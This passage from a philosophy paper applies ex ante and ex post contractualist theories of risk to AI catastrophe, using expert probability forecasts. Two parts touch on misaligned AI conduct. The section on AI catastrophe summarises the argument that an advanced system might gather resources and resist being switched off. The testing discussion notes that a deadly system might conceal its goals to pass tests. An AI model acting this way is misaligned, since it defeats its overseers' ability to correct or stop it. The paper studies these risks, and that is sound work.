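Another reply to Zameska is that justifiability was always hypothetical, so whether anyone actually occupies a standpoint should not matter. Martin (2024), in *Navigating Nonidentity*, quotes Scanlon's recent remark that the relevant objections "are not objections of particular individuals" but reasons that anyone in a certain position would have. Rahul Kumar develops this into a view on which we can owe something to whoever fits a description, even if there is not yet a fact about who that is. Martin objects that a reason always belongs to some person, and that standpoints matter only because they represent individuals.

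Zameska agrees, arguing that it would be absurd to give a standpoint we know to be empty the same weight as an occupied one. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that someone who certainly exists must always take priority over someone who may well exist. In *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, Floris (2026) argues that people in the distant future already have moral status as "expected persons". A contractualist who extended this idea to the box could give its possible occupant some weight before anyone knew whether anyone was inside.

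### Complaints at full strength

Zameska defines an ex post theory as one that does not discount harms for their improbability. Otsuka and Rüger do discount them, so "ex post" refers to two very different theories.

The discounted and undiscounted views differ most over shared risks. With Ex Post Discounting, the strongest complaint against releasing the gas over California is 0.00025. Without discounting, every Californian has a complaint of 10,000 against Bob's 1,000, so the government must let Bob lose his leg. It must do the same in Wheel and Guns, since linking people's risks makes no difference to complaints that ignore probability. The undiscounted view is therefore strict about shared risks, and it would be just as strict if the chance of harm were one in a trillion or if Charlotte Williams were the only person exposed.

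This severity is hard to confine to dangerous gases. The ex post view already had trouble justifying driving in a large city, where someone is almost certain to die. Endörfer points out that if we never discount complaints by the probability of harm, even a single trip is hard to justify, since the brakes might fail. The pedestrian who might die has a complaint of 10,000, and the driver would lose only some convenience by staying at home.

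But the driver might also die at home, since almost every option carries some chance of killing somebody. If Bob loses a leg, the chance that he will die of the injury is surely greater than one in forty million. Without discounting, he then has a complaint of 10,000 too, and the government no longer has to protect California. The severe verdict in Gas depends on the stipulation that nobody could die in Florida. In real decisions, a contractualist who never discounted would nearly always face ties and have to break them by something other than the strength of people's complaints.

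If she tried to avoid this by ignoring harms that are too unlikely to be foreseeable, the Californians' complaints would drop from 10,000 to zero, because the harm in Gas is extremely unlikely. She would then be even more lenient toward the gas than someone who uses Ex Post Discounting.

### Two descriptions of the same people

Zameska does not discuss cases like Gas, so applying his distinction to them goes beyond his argument. We can describe someone at risk either as "a Californian exposed to the gas", a definite standpoint that forty million people occupy, or as "a Californian whom the gas kills", an indefinite standpoint that almost certainly no one occupies.

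If we use the first description and do not discount, the government must choose Florida, because actual people have full complaints about death. If we use the second, choosing Florida would almost certainly mean taking an actual man's leg for the sake of nobody, which is the kind of mistake Zameska wants us to avoid. His distinction can therefore support either verdict.

Gun and Box contain the same ambiguity. The person facing the revolver exists, but there is only a one-in-six chance that there is a person whom the bullet will kill. To make the two cases fair beforehand, Zameska suggests in a footnote that we could select someone from a large population, who then has a one-in-six chance of ending up in the box. The selected person is real too, so "the person selected for the box" is a definite standpoint. Either she is inside and will die if you press the button, or she is somewhere else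 and safe. The person facing the revolver is in much the same situation, since the chamber is either loaded or empty.

The person facing the revolver gets priority only if we describe the two people differently. Both standpoints are definite if we describe the people by the danger they face, and both are indefinite if we describe them by the deaths that might result.

Martin's discussion suggests how a contractualist might choose between descriptions of a standpoint. She says that a description should be narrow enough that the reasons we attribute to a standpoint are ones its actual occupants have. Otherwise, we could define standpoints to suit whatever conclusion we wanted. In one of her cases, a health service can offer an expensive treatment or a cheaper, less effective one, and each would help different patients. A patient who could receive only the cheaper treatment has no reason to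 object that it is less effective, even if we describe her as "a future patient", because the alternative would give her nothing. But if we can't tell which treatment a patient could receive, the broad description is reasonable, because there is a real person who, for all we know, could end up with either.

There are also real people in Gas who could end up either dead or unharmed, which is a reason to describe them as exposed. But each of them can say only "I have a one-in-forty-million chance of dying", while "I will die" could be said only by someone whom the gas kills.

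| Standpoint and objection | Chance that someone occupies the standpoint | Strength of the objection | The two multiplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed to the gas: "I might die" | 100% | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| Killed by the gas: "I will die" | 1 in 40 million | 10,000 | 0.00025 |
| Exposed to the gas: "I will die" | 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The complaint of 10,000 combines the certainty that people are exposed with the objection of people who die. Zameska combines them in the same way for the person facing the revolver. The requirement that complaints belong to actual people does not support the view that any chance of death, however small, gives an actual person a full complaint. A contractualist could insist on that view, but it is a separate claim about risk.

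The requirement that a complaint have an actual person behind it also does not settle the disagreement between ex ante and ex post contractualists. In Wheel, every resident is an actual person, and so is whoever the ball hits.

The choice of description also matters for Zameska's defence of the common preference for saving identified people. He says we know that a trapped miner exists, whereas the future miners a safety programme would protect may never exist. This contrast doesn't apply to Gareth's hundred colleagues in Frick's mine, who already exist. We could call their standpoint indefinite only by describing them as "miners who will die without the safety work", and Zameska doesn't describe the person facing the revolver that way.

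### Discounting by occupancy

For cases where the burdens on the two sides are unequal, Zameska tentatively proposes discounting a complaint by the chance that nobody occupies the standpoint. The complaint in Box is then 10,000 × 1/6, or about 1,667, while the complaint in Gun stays at 10,000. He says the discount reflects how likely it is that a justification is possible, not how strong the complaint is. He leaves open how well contractualist theory supports the proposal, and notes that we rarely have precise probabilities for whether a standpoint is occupied.

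The proposal would help with some cases. If the revolver's target could lose only a leg, her complaint would be 1,000, so you should fire the revolver and spare the box. In Box (Massive), each of the hundred people has a complaint of 1,667. A partial aggregationist who counts complaints at least a tenth as strong as the strongest opposing one could add these up to about 166,700 and conclude that you should fire. But if the chance that the box is full were only one in twenty, each complaint would be 500, which is too weak to count, even if the box might contain a million people.

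Zameska discounts a complaint only for the chance that nobody occupies the standpoint, which has implausible implications in other cases. Suppose the revolver has a million chambers and one bullet, and there is a 99 per cent chance that someone is in the box. The complaint against firing has a strength of 10,000, and the complaint against destroying the box has a strength of 9,900. You would therefore have to destroy the box, almost certainly killing someone, to spare another person a one-in-a-million risk.

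He also suggests that ex ante contractualists could discount both for the chance that a standpoint is empty and for the chance that its occupant escapes harm. This solves the problem of the million chambers, because the complaint against firing falls to 0.01. But in the original choice, the person facing the revolver certainly exists and has a one-in-six risk of death, while the person in the box has a one-in-six chance of existing and would certainly die. Both complaints come to 1,667, so we would again toss a coin in the case that was meant to refute equal treatment.

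The proposal's results in Wheel, Guns and Gas again depend on how we describe the Californians. If the standpoint is "a Californian who dies", the chance that somebody occupies it is the chance of at least one death. The complaints are then the same as those that Ex Post Discounting gives the worst-off position, so the proposal is just as lenient toward a shared risk. If the standpoint is "a Californian at risk of death", somebody is certain to occupy it, so the complaint is an undiscounted 10,000 in all three cases.

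## An AI catastrophe that threatens everyone alive

Steuwer chose the odds in Gas so that the expected number of deaths would be exactly one. Curran imagined a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone in a country. Some people who build or study AI think it might kill everyone now alive, and they give probabilities far higher than Steuwer's or Curran's.

People who worry about an AI catastrophe mostly fear systems that are more capable than people and have goals that conflict with ours. Kasirzadeh (2024) sets out the usual reasoning in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. An advanced system with a harmless-sounding goal might still try to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it achieve almost any goal. People might die as a result.

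Otsuka, Steuwer and Rüger worked out their rules for cases about comets, lotteries and vaccines. Applying these rules to AI, using experts' probability estimates, goes beyond what any of them argues, as do the calculations below.

### What the estimates cover

Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by counting past ones, so every estimate is a matter of judgement. The newest figures from an expert panel are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a survey from May and June 2026. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

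The answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. In a slow scenario, where AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert put the chance at 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. In a rapid scenario, where AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures for the same years were 1, 5 and 10 per cent. With no scenario specified, they were 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

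These estimates include catastrophes short of extinction, such as one that killed a tenth of humanity. The figures for 2100 largely concern people not yet born, so the 2050 figures are a better guide to the danger to people alive today.

A few researchers have estimated the chance that AI will kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he thought there was a greater than 10 per cent chance of this happening within the next decade. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was his personal view and that he considers the risk from current models low. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 per cent did not seem unreasonable, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could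 Kill Humans* reports. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects higher estimates, including one of about 50 per cent from Geoffrey Irving, who gave no time frame.

A better-known figure comes from the research group AI Impacts, which asked AI researchers in December 2024 how likely AI was to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). People who permanently lost control over their future would have a serious complaint, but they might all still be alive, so we can't use this figure as a risk of death.

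| Estimate | Outcome | Probability | Compared with Gas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gas | All forty million Californians die | 0.0000025% | 1 |
| Median expert, slow progress, by 2030 | More than a tenth of people die | 0.08% | 32,000 times as likely |
| Median expert, no scenario, by 2050 | More than a tenth of people die | 2% | 800,000 times |
| Median expert, rapid progress, by 2050 | More than a tenth of people die | 5% | 2 million times |
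| Hubinger, within a decade | Everyone dies | over 10% | over 4 million times |

### One twentieth of a complaint

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone alive and a 95 per cent chance that it will kill nobody. If a complaint against certain death has a strength of 10,000, Ex Post Discounting gives the worst-off person a complaint of 500, which is one twentieth as strong. In Gas, the fraction was one forty-millionth.

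If eight billion people instead faced independent risks of 5 per cent, somebody would be certain to die and the strongest complaint would be 10,000. Linking the risks makes the strongest complaint 20 times weaker. In California, replacing the guns with the gas made it about 25 million times weaker. Linking people's risks can't weaken the strongest complaint by more than a factor of 1/*p*, where *p* is each person's risk, because the complaint is always between *p* times full strength and full strength. So the ex post view has much less room for leniency when the shared risk is large, however many people share it.

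Almost any inconvenience was enough to justify releasing the gas, but a 5 per cent risk of death is justified only if somebody would otherwise lose more than a twentieth as much as a person loses by dying. Neither life without cars, which counted as 100, nor a two-month limp, which counted as 50, would be enough.

At 1,000, Bob Johnson's leg would still be enough unless the ex post contractualist accepted partial aggregation, which would let the complaints of eight billion people outweigh his.

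The rule also requires an estimate of how likely the harm is. With the estimates in the table, the strongest complaint could be anywhere from 8 to more than 1,000. Lawyers can argue for action without an agreed probability. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, because uncertainty about a grave and irreversible harm does not excuse delay. An ex post contractualist who discounts complaints can't reach that conclusion without first deciding how likely the harm is.

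### When a catastrophe leaves survivors

So far, we have assumed that either everyone dies or nobody does. We can relax this assumption by splitting the risk into two stages, as in an execution lottery that *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* mentions in a footnote. The first stage determines whether anyone will be executed, and the second determines who.

Let *q* be the chance that a catastrophe happens and *f* the fraction of people it kills, with everyone equally likely to be among them. Each person's risk of death is then *q* × *f*. An ex ante contractualist discounts a complaint by both *q* and *f*. Ex Post Discounting discounts it only by *q*, because if the catastrophe happens, whoever is worst off will die.

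Suppose each of eight billion people has a 1 per cent risk of death. This risk could take any of the following forms.

| | Everyone dies | A tenth die | A hundredth die |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of the catastrophe (*q*) | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Deaths if it happens | 8 billion | 800 million | 80 million |
| Each person's risk | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Expected deaths | 80 million | 80 million | 80 million |
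| If one person dies, chance that a given other person does too | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst-off person's complaint | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of a full complaint | 1% | 10% | 100% |

If people's risks were independent, the number of deaths would almost certainly be within 50,000 of 80 million, which is very close to the last column. In the middle column, people's risks are only weakly correlated, and the complaint is ten times as strong as when the risk is perfectly shared.

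If the technology's benefits gave somebody a complaint of 500 against abandoning it, an ex post contractualist would have to accept the risk in the first column and refuse the other two. A developer could turn the risk in the second column into the one in the first by making failures ten times rarer and ten times deadlier. This would make nobody safer, but it would reduce the strongest complaint from 1,000 to 100.

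This comparison holds each person's risk fixed, whereas the institute's experts estimated the chance that a catastrophe would happen. If there is a 5 per cent chance that at least a tenth of humanity will die, the worst-off person has an ex post complaint of at least 500, however many people would survive. The ex ante complaint depends on the number of survivors. It could be as low as 50, if the catastrophe killed exactly a tenth of humanity and each person's own risk was therefore 0.5 per cent, or as high as 500, if it killed everyone and each person's risk was 5 per cent.

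### Which pattern is realistic

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the pattern in the first column. He told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he was talking about "literally everyone on the planet dying" and that he considered this the most likely outcome. One suggested way AI could cause this is with an engineered virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, replied that making such a virus takes many delicate steps in the right order and that an attempt would probably fail.

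Even a successful attack might leave survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that extinction needs a separate explanation because people live in many different places and conditions, and some could adapt after a disaster. They also give a reason to expect people's risks to be correlated, which is that important institutions may fail together if they rely on the same models and infrastructure.

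A small number of survivors would make little difference to the complaints. If the catastrophe killed 99.9 per cent of people and each person's risk stayed at 1 per cent, eight million would survive, but the strongest complaint would rise only from 100 to about 100.1. The ex post view becomes much stricter only if realistic catastrophes are far smaller than extinction and correspondingly more likely.

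There is some evidence that they are. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. "Catastrophic" meant worse than "severe", a category that also covered financial losses. For physical harm, the "severe" category ended at a million deaths, which is only about one in eight thousand people alive.

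Kasirzadeh contrasts *decisive* catastrophes, which are abrupt and enormous, with *accumulative* ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken economies and institutions until a further shock causes a collapse from which humanity can't recover. If some of the early disruptions are deadly, there will probably be victims long before the final collapse, and the ex post contractualist can object on their behalf. But a system that spreads false information or puts people out of work may do great damage without killing anyone, so an accumulative catastrophe does not guarantee a strong complaint about death.

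The expert estimates can be read as complaints of particular ranked positions. If a tenth of eight billion people die, the 800 millionth worst-off person is among them, so a 2 per cent chance of this gives that position a complaint of at least 200. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62 per cent. If every such event killed at least 50 people, the fiftieth worst-off person would have a complaint of at least 6,200. The eight-billionth position has a complaint only if nobody survives.

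Looking only at the worst-off position can miss the risk of extinction. Suppose AI is certain to kill one person in an ordinary accident. The strongest complaint against developing it is then 10,000, and adding a 5 per cent chance of extinction does not change it. To account for the extinction risk, the ex post contractualist has to compare developing AI with a second option that would cause the same accident without the risk. Everyone outside the worst-off position then has a complaint of 500 against the more dangerous option.

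### Running the same risk a hundred times

Contractualists test principles as well as single acts. A principle that lets developers impose a 1 per cent shared risk would let them do so more than once. Suppose they do so a hundred times, and each time either everyone dies or no one does. If the risks are independent, the chance that humanity survives them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The chance of catastrophe is therefore about 63 per cent, and the strongest complaint is about 6,340.

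In Guns, there was a 63 per cent chance that somebody would die, but Charlotte Williams's own risk remained one in forty million. Here, the same people face the risk every time, so her own risk rises to 63 per cent, as does everyone else's. Ex ante and ex post contractualists therefore agree on how strong the complaint against the principle is.

Assessing each act separately gives a very different result. The complaint against the first use of the permission is 100, and as long as everyone survives, the complaint against each later use, up to the hundredth, is also 100. If abandoning the technology each time would give somebody a complaint of 200, an act contractualist has to approve every use, although together they will probably kill everyone. Someone who assesses the principle can refuse the permission. If the complaint on the other side were 1,000, like the one about Bob's leg, they would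 accept at most ten uses.

The experts' estimates already combine the results of many decisions. Spread evenly over 24 years, the 5 per cent risk by 2050 is about 0.21 per cent a year, which gives a complaint of 21. If five companies contributed equally, each one's contribution in a single year would justify a complaint of only about 4, and each could say that its rivals would carry on without it. According to Financial Express, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described this pressure and called for companies to coordinate. A principle contractualist has a reason to agree with him, because only the companies' combined conduct produces a complaint of 500.

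However, the occasions may not be independent. Suppose that developers use the same safety method each time, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it is fatally flawed and will fail the first time it is used. If the first system is safe, so are the other ninety-nine, and the total risk is still 1 per cent.

A correlation between the results of different acts is a better reason for leniency than a correlation between the fates of different people, which leaves each person in as much danger as before. Linking the results of the hundred acts lowers everyone's total risk from 63 per cent to 1 per cent, so all contractualists who discount complaints can treat those acts more leniently.

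### Patients who need the technology

The ex post contractualist also has to consider people who would be worse off without advanced AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. In 2023, the three diseases killed about 2.5 million.

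Suppose that a million patients will die unless we build a powerful AI system, which will find a cure for all of them. Building the system also creates a 5 per cent chance that everyone alive will die, including the patients. The expected number of deaths is 400 million if we build it and a million if we don't.

Each patient has a 95 per cent chance of survival if we build the system and none if we don't, so the complaint against abandoning it is 9,500. Everyone else would certainly survive without it, so their complaint against building it is 500.

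| Version | Complaint against abandoning the system | Complaint against building it | Who prevails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ex ante, patients already ill | 9,500 | 500 | Patients |
| Ex ante, everyone equally likely to fall ill | None | About 499 | Everyone else |
| Ex Post Discounting, strongest complaint decides | 9,500 | 500 | Patients |
| Ex Post Discounting, adding complaints at least a tenth as strong | 9.5 billion in total | 500 each, too weak to count | Patients |
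| Francis's view, patients already ill | 9.5 billion in total | About 4 trillion in total | Everyone else |
| No discounting, numbers break ties | 10,000, from a million people | 10,000, from eight billion people | Everyone else |

An ex ante contractualist's answer depends on whether the patients are already ill. If no one is ill yet, each person has only a 0.0125 per cent chance of needing the cure, which is a poor reason to accept a 5 per cent chance of death. The ex post contractualist sides with the patients in both cases, because without the cure a million people will die of the disease, whoever they are.

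If we go by the strongest complaint, the number of patients makes no difference. Even a single patient would prevail whenever the shared risk is below 50 per cent. At 49 per cent, the patient's complaint is 5,100 and everyone else's is 4,900, so we would have to accept nearly four billion expected deaths to give one person a 51 per cent chance of survival.

Partial aggregation stops this much earlier. With a cutoff of one tenth, other people's complaints begin to count when the shared risk reaches about 9.1 per cent, and they then easily outweigh those of a million patients. The patients would therefore win if we use the median expert's figure for 2050, but lose if we use Hubinger's.

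All this assumes that the cure will work. Many of the institute's forecasters doubted that treatments discovered by AI would reduce deaths from these diseases much in the near term, because poverty and inadequate health systems keep those deaths high. Suppose the system has only a 3 per cent chance of finding a cure, which would save all million patients. Their complaint then falls to 285, less than everyone else's 500, so we should not build the system.

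But suppose the system will certainly find a treatment that gives each patient an independent 3 per cent chance of recovery. About 30,000 patients will then recover unless the catastrophe happens. Someone who would have recovered now has a complaint of 9,500 against abandoning the system, and the patients prevail again. Each patient's prospects are the same as when the cure was unlikely to be found. Ex Post Discounting therefore favours technologies that benefit scattered individuals but endanger everyone at once.

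The technology could be a good bet even for people who aren't dying. The same experts forecast that American life expectancy in 2100 would be 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. Suppose a woman has forty years left, and the system would add ten more but has a 5 per cent chance of killing her at once. She can expect 47.5 more years if we build it and 40 if we don't. If everyone were in her position, Frick's argument about Clara would apply to the whole of humanity, and since the risk is shared, an ex post contractualist would have no reason to disagree. But most adults alive today will die long before 2100 and would gain much less than ten years. At the same risk, a person with forty years left needs to gain a little over two for the bet to be worthwhile.

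### If the danger is already settled

Whether a newly trained AI system would kill people may already depend on facts about its goals that nobody has been able to discover. If those facts fully determine the outcome, then once developers release the system, either it is certain to kill everyone or it is certain to kill no one. The 5 per cent figure then measures only our ignorance, whereas in Gas the reaction was a matter of chance.

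Frick uses epistemic probabilities, so nothing changes for him. An ex post contractualist who does the same still calculates a complaint of 500. Steuwer has more difficulty, because he discounts complaints by objective chances. Each person's objective chance of death is now either 0 or 100 per cent, so the complaint against releasing the system is either 0 or 10,000, and the developers can't tell which.

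In Dust, Steuwer solved a similar problem by describing the victim as "the Californian with the trait", but no description solves the problem here. "Everyone now alive" refers to the same people whether the system is deadly or safe, and "the people whom the system will kill" may refer to nobody.

Steuwer could say that releasing the system is wrong if it is deadly and permissible if it is safe. James describes a similar ex post view, on which we may rely on the available evidence when we decide, but whether we did the right thing depends on the facts. Steuwer's answer would not tell the developers what to do. If he instead averages the two possible complaints, he gets 0.05 × 10,000, or 500, as though the danger were a matter of chance. He might increase this figure because doomed people have a further grievance, but even if each death then counted as 12,000, the complaint would be only 600.

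In practice, the facts at the time a system is released may only partly determine whether it causes a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the system has goals hostile to people, and a hostile system would have a 50 per cent chance of defeating every attempt to stop it. The overall risk is still 5 per cent. But if the system is hostile, each person's objective risk on its release is 50 per cent, so the people it killed would be luckless rather than doomed.

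The most important difference is that developers can investigate facts that are already settled, while no test can reveal the result of a random event that hasn't happened yet. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a system is deadly. A test would catch four out of five deadly systems with no false alarms, and the developers would abandon any system that failed. Testing would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 5 to 1 per cent, so everyone has a complaint of 400 against releasing the system without the test. Like Teresa when she chose a medicine for Adam and Bill, the developers can't plead ignorance that they could easily have avoided.

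A real test might be much less reliable, because a deadly system might pass it by concealing its goals. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's researchers have observed models behaving deceptively in controlled experiments.

Testing also takes time, and some patients may die while they wait. If a delay is certain to kill even one patient, the patient who dies has a complaint of 9,500 against it, far stronger than anyone's complaint of 400 against skipping the test. The ex post contractualist who looks for the strongest complaint must then release the system untested. Adding up complaints at least a tenth as strong as the strongest gives the same result, since 400 is less than a tenth of 9,500. On Francis's view, the complaints of eight billion people do count, and the developers must run the test.
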